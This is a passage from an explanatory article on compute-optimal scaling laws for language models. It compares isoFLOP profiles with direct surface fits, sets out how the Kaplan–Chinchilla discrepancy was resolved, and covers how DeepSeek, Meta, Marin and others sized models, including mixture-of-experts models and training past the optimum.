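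The smaller search is also much better conditioned. When an optimizer adjusts all five constants together, the error changes steeply with α and β but hardly at all with A and B, so the optimizer can meet its stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values. In one simulated example, the largest curvature of the error was 3.5 × 10¹¹ times the smallest when all five constants were adjusted together, and about 11 times the smallest with variable projection.

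Direct fits also make better use of the data. Czech and colleagues tested this on a symmetrical surface with correctly centred grids, where Approach 2 has no bias, and added noise similar to that in real experiments. The exponents from Approach 2 had about eight times the variance of those from direct fits. One reason is that, with five budgets, Approach 2 estimates 17 numbers (15 parabola coefficients and two for the line), while a direct fit estimates only the surface's five constants.

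A carefully run Approach 3 search was about as precise as variable projection in this test, so variable projection's main advantage is that it is easier to run reliably. However, the simulated losses came from the same formula that the direct methods fitted. Real losses may not follow that formula, which would make the gain in precision less useful.

### Why direct fits can also mislead

Direct fits to the Chinchilla runs have produced very different answers. Czech and colleagues fitted the surface to 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOPs and obtained values of a between 0.557 and 0.567, while Besiroglu and colleagues had found 0.513 with 240 runs. At Gopher's budget, the new constants imply an optimal model of 112 to 124 billion parameters, with six to eight tokens per parameter, compared with 72 billion parameters under the Besiroglu constants. The new fits agreed with each other despite using several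 measures of error, so the choice of runs probably explains most of the difference. They are a poor basis for a long extrapolation because they left out the largest runs and were meant only to check one software package against another.

Surfaces that fit the same runs well, by the same measure of error, can still predict very different compute requirements. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard Approach 3 search, with 3,125 starting guesses, to four sets of training runs. Three were isoFLOP experiments, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3. The researchers then looked for other surfaces that fitted each dataset at least as well and compared their predictions for models with 20 tokens per parameter, at 300 times the largest compute budget in the data. Depending on the dataset, the extreme surfaces differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

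Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, so many other surfaces could fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei established this with a branch-and-bound search, which divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the error within each box, and discards any box that cannot contain a better fit than the best one so far. However, a better search does not always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data with a simpler, three-constant formula, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum error still predicted compute values that differed by a factor of 75.

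These ranges describe the compute needed to reach a given loss, which depends heavily on E. The formula for the best model size does not contain E, so the best size could be less uncertain, but Mlodozeniec and Frei did not report its uncertainty.

Variable projection does not fully solve the problem either. It minimises the squared error of the losses, and it cannot be applied directly to the usual objective, which is a Huber loss on the logarithms of the losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote that the usual objective had extrapolated better in their experience, but they gave no figures.

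The result also depends on which combinations of model size and tokens the researchers train. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied experiments in which every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Substituting D = kN into the surface gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β).

If α and β are nearly equal, both penalties shrink at nearly the same rate as N grows. The runs then determine the sum of the penalties but not each one's share, and the best model size depends on those shares.

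IsoFLOP profiles avoid this problem because the number of tokens per parameter varies along each curve. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether the token-to-parameter ratios in an experiment vary enough to separate A from B. DeepMind's runs, with 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, passed, but 13 of the 24 published designs that Kricheli's group checked failed. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports unstable fits with highly correlated constants when the formula is fitted separately for each optimizer. That study's design, with only four ratios from 30 to 200, also failed the test.

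Kricheli and colleagues then trained two sets of models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The first set used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the second varied model size and token count independently. Fits to the second set predicted unseen losses better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the first set implied a value of 0.36 for the exponent a, and the second implied 0.68. Neither is a reliable estimate, and the second fit set E to zero, the lowest value allowed. In a similar comparison on ten public collections of training runs, the more varied designs did better only about half the time.

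The surface formula itself may be wrong. Because it adds the two penalties, it implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however many tokens the model trains on. *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested this with a grid of 404 training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. The additive surface was accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by several percent where model size and token count were most out of balance.

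Raising the sum of the penalties to a power k reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the largest budgets, the two fitted formulas gave optimal tokens-per-parameter ratios that differed by a factor of up to 100, and the new formula followed the measured trend more closely.

Fitting an isoFLOP parabola requires only that the loss has a smooth minimum and that the grid is close to it, so the fit does not depend on either formula. The line through the minima does still assume that N_opt follows a power law. The loss curve remains lopsided under the new formula, because the ratio of the third derivative to the second at the minimum is still β − α for any k. For the same α and β, a centred grid therefore shifts the fitted minimum by about the same amount.

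## How the method has been used, and what moves the optimum

An isoFLOP profile measures the best model size for one training recipe and one dataset, and a change in either can move the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the effect of the data by repeating the experiment on two other datasets, at four compute budgets each. The exponent a was 0.49 on DeepMind's main dataset, 0.50 on C4 (a collection of web text) and 0.53 on code from GitHub. All three values lie within the range that DeepMind got by refitting samples of the results from its main dataset (0.462 to 0.534), so the differences could be noise. On all three datasets, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew at nearly equal rates.

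### The conflict with Kaplan's scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had reached a very different answer in 2020, a = 0.73. By that rule, with ten times more compute, the best model is 5.4 times larger but trains on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's use of a single learning-rate schedule for all training runs.

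In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) pointed out a gap in this explanation. DeepMind had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. To find the cause, they copied the main features of Kaplan's setup, then corrected one suspected fault at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The models had 5 to 901 million parameters, and the budgets went up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget, they drew an isoFLOP curve and found its lowest point by interpolating between the trained sizes instead of fitting a parabola.

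| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

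The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, the exponent in Kaplan's raw results. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 after correcting for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old compute count and warmup, they got 0.717, close to the corrected 0.73.

The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute of the model's last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. That layer uses a small share of a large model's compute but most of a tiny model's, so their count was about 10 percent too low for the larger models and about 90 percent too low for the smallest. As a result, the best models at small budgets looked smaller than they were, which made the fitted line too steep.

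Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs to its peak. In Kaplan's setup it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets this was longer than the optimal run, so models had to train on extra tokens to get past it. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter, and the exponent fell to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind had suggested, then lowered the exponent only to 0.57 and roughly doubled the compute the experiment required.

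The rest of the gap came from the optimizer settings, mainly the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between updates of its weights. Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models received only a few hundred updates. When batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting were tuned for each model size, the exponents were 0.52 and 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. Decay still lowers the loss, especially at larger budgets, but it barely changes the optimal model size.

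These faults all distort the results of small models most, so they change the slope of the line instead of shifting it evenly. They also shrink with scale, and DeepMind's runs were much larger. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio, but they estimated from their tuning data that the effect was small. Settings tuned only on RefinedWeb also gave a similar exponent on OpenWebText2.

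### DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3

DeepSeek used isoFLOP profiles to plan an early pair of language models, described in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). The company tried about ten model sizes at each of eight budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. It measured model size as M, the number of FLOPs per training token, instead of counting parameters, so that C = MD. M includes the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which 6N leaves out, and DeepSeek reported that 6N could be wrong by up to 50 percent for small models. M still omits the last layer, the same omission that steepened Kaplan's line. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also uses FLOPs per token in its profiles.

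DeepSeek found that the best split of compute between model size and training data depended on the dataset. The exponent for model size was 0.450 on an early version of its own dataset, 0.524 on an improved version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it considered the cleanest of the three. It concluded that with better data, a larger share of added compute should go to model size, perhaps because clear, coherent text is easier to learn from and leaves more to gain from extra capacity.

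Porian and colleagues doubt that quality explains the highest value. Their exponent on OpenWebText2 was 0.518, and they suggest that DeepSeek's runs had to repeat data, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens. The arithmetic supports this, because at DeepSeek's largest budget a model with 20 tokens per parameter needs about 32 billion tokens, and smaller models at that budget need more. A model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, so repetition at the top budgets would push the minimum there toward larger models and raise the exponent. This leaves DeepSeek's comparison between the two versions of its own dataset as evidence for an effect of quality, since the exponent rose with quality there too.

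When the dataset cannot grow, repeating it may greatly increase the optimal model size. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law for models that read a fixed dataset many times. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOPs, the law predicts an optimum about 7,000 times the 250 billion parameters given by a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, totalled over an ensemble of models that make predictions together. The factor is so large partly because the comparison model stays at 250 billion parameters however much compute is available. With unlimited new text, the same ratio and compute budget would give 29 trillion parameters, about one-sixtieth of the predicted total. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, and the team checked its training settings at only 16 times the compute used in the fit.

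Meta used IsoFLOP profiles to size the largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta's fitted line had a token exponent b of 0.537. Extrapolating it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest profiled budget, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

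With b at 0.537, the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 19 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, from roughly 22 at Meta's largest experimental budget to 41 at the full budget. Using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 at the full budget would have led to a model of about 560 billion parameters.

Meta observed that the profiles became flatter as the budget grew, and inferred that a small error in size would hardly affect the final model. On Epoch's surface, a given percentage error in size does raise the loss about 85 percent less at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs than at 10²¹. But the error wastes the same share of the budget at any scale, which is why Czech and colleagues could put the cost of a possible error in Meta's fit at over a million dollars.

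### Mixture-of-experts models

All of these experiments used dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, the ones a token passes through, so N in C ≈ 6ND becomes the active count. The total number of parameters is then a separate choice.

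Adding experts moves the optimum toward more data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts at every budget it examined. This is plausibly because inactive experts add capacity with little extra compute, so performance is limited less by capacity and more by data.

The ratios in a recent report from Microsoft AI fit this pattern. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an MoE model with 35 billion active parameters and about a trillion in total, and places the compute-optimal region at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft tests architecture changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size that all have the same ratio. A ladder works well for comparing two designs, but it cannot locate the best ratio because the ratio is held fixed.

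IsoFLOP profiles can locate that ratio for an MoE in the same way as for a dense model. *JTok* (2026) trained an MoE with 145 experts at five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, then added a module called JTok-M to the best model at each budget. The module adds parameters tied to individual tokens and requires almost no extra compute. It lowered the loss by 2.2 percent, equivalent to saving 35 percent of the compute. Using the best model at each budget makes the baseline fair, but these sizes were optimal without the module, and the best size with it could be different.

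### Unequal exponents

The optimal numbers of parameters and tokens do not always grow at similar rates. The clearest case is protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids the way ordinary language models predict words. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found exponents of a = 0.776 for parameters and b = 0.230 for tokens in models that fill in hidden amino acids. With ten times as much compute, the optimal model is then about six times larger but trains on only 1.7 times as many tokens. For models that predict the next amino acid, the exponents were 0.578 and 0.422, so the optimum depends on the training task as well as the data.

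Some language models show a smaller imbalance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports values of *a* between 0.60 and 0.63 for a type of model whose loss the researchers could only estimate through a bound. They compared four estimators, whose loss values differed by up to 1 but whose minimums fell at nearly the same model size. An estimator that adds about the same amount to every loss on a profile moves the curve up or down without changing the model size at its minimum.

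Unequal exponents can also result from a study's method, as Kaplan's did. An earlier study by Henighan and colleagues, which covered several kinds of data, found exponents close to 0.73. Porian and colleagues note that it counted compute as Kaplan did and used the same long warmup. They also cite work by Bachmann and colleagues that found an exponent below 0.5, a = 0.35, for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network. They consider it an open question whether Chinchilla's equal growth holds for images.

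### Open profiles and the Delphi forecast

Few outsiders could afford to repeat such experiments, and laboratories rarely publish the models they train for them. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) released 255 models trained at fixed budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, 85 on each of three public datasets. They used isoFLOP profiles because earlier work had found them more stable than fitting many constants at once.

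They used the profiles to pick the best model at each compute budget, then compared those models to learn which gaps in performance close as compute grows. On one dataset, the loss on humanities questions was 29 percent higher than on science and mathematics questions at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but within 5 percent at 10²⁰. Gaps between varieties of English did not always close. With each tenfold increase in compute, the models fell a further 0.3 to 0.9 percent behind on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English, relative to American English.

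In May 2026, Marin, an open project that trains language models, took the approach much further with Delphi, which it presented in a post called "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". The model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a set of models trained at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The card's own model, which has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, is far up the right-hand side of a profile. It is more than four times the optimal size for its budget on Epoch's surface.

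Marin used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. It registered the forecast in advance, so nobody could choose a fit afterward to match the outcome. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, although the runs used to make it took about 300 times less compute.

The forecast is strong evidence that Marin can predict the loss of a model trained with its recipe, but much weaker evidence that 25 billion parameters was the best size. On Epoch's surface, a model 1.7 times too large or too small at 10²³ FLOPs would have a loss only 0.2 percent above the minimum. If Delphi's IsoFLOP curve has a similar shape, a forecast of the minimum loss could be accurate to 0.2 percent even if the model size was off by a factor of 1.7. Marin trained the model sizes it had forecast to be optimal at 10²¹, 10²²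 and 10²³ FLOPs with several random seeds, but repeating one size measures only the variation between runs. To confirm the best size, Marin would have to compare models of other sizes at the same budget.

A model's loss can be predictable even when its size is not compute-optimal, as two of Marin's later MoE runs show. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes one model with 16 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per active parameter, and another with 2 billion trained on 10 trillion, or about 5,000. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, and both finished within 1 percent of their target loss.

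### Training past the optimum

Marin made the second model small on purpose. An isoFLOP profile minimises the compute spent on training and takes no account of what the model costs to run afterwards. Running a dense model takes about 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, so if T is the number of tokens it will process in use, the total cost is roughly

6ND + 2NT.

The larger T is, the more a developer gains by reducing N, even if a smaller model needs extra training to reach the same loss.

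The 1.4-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example shows roughly when this saves compute overall. The compute-optimal model that matches its loss needs 15 percent less training compute but has about 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller model takes an extra 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, but uses 2.3 × 10⁹ fewer FLOPs for every token it processes in use. Its total compute is therefore lower after about 66 billion tokens, which is roughly half the number it was trained on and far fewer than a popular model can process.

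Developers often go much further from the optimum. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Microsoft AI tests its designs near the compute-optimal ratio but uses 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main runs, because it wants compact models for heavy use. The base model of MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter in its main training phase.

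*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball, a model with 2 billion active parameters, beats the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the tests Marin published with the older model. Snowball used a tenth of the training compute. The comparison does not isolate the effect of longer training, because Snowball also has a different architecture.

Compute-optimal size can still be a useful reference point for such decisions, since the left-hand side of a profile shows how much higher the loss is for a smaller-than-optimal model at the same training budget. Dial lists compute-optimal size as one of six factors in the size of Marin's largest model. That model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. The first factor Dial lists is the deadline. Marin had 768 chips and had to finish by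 December, which left about 80 days for training.
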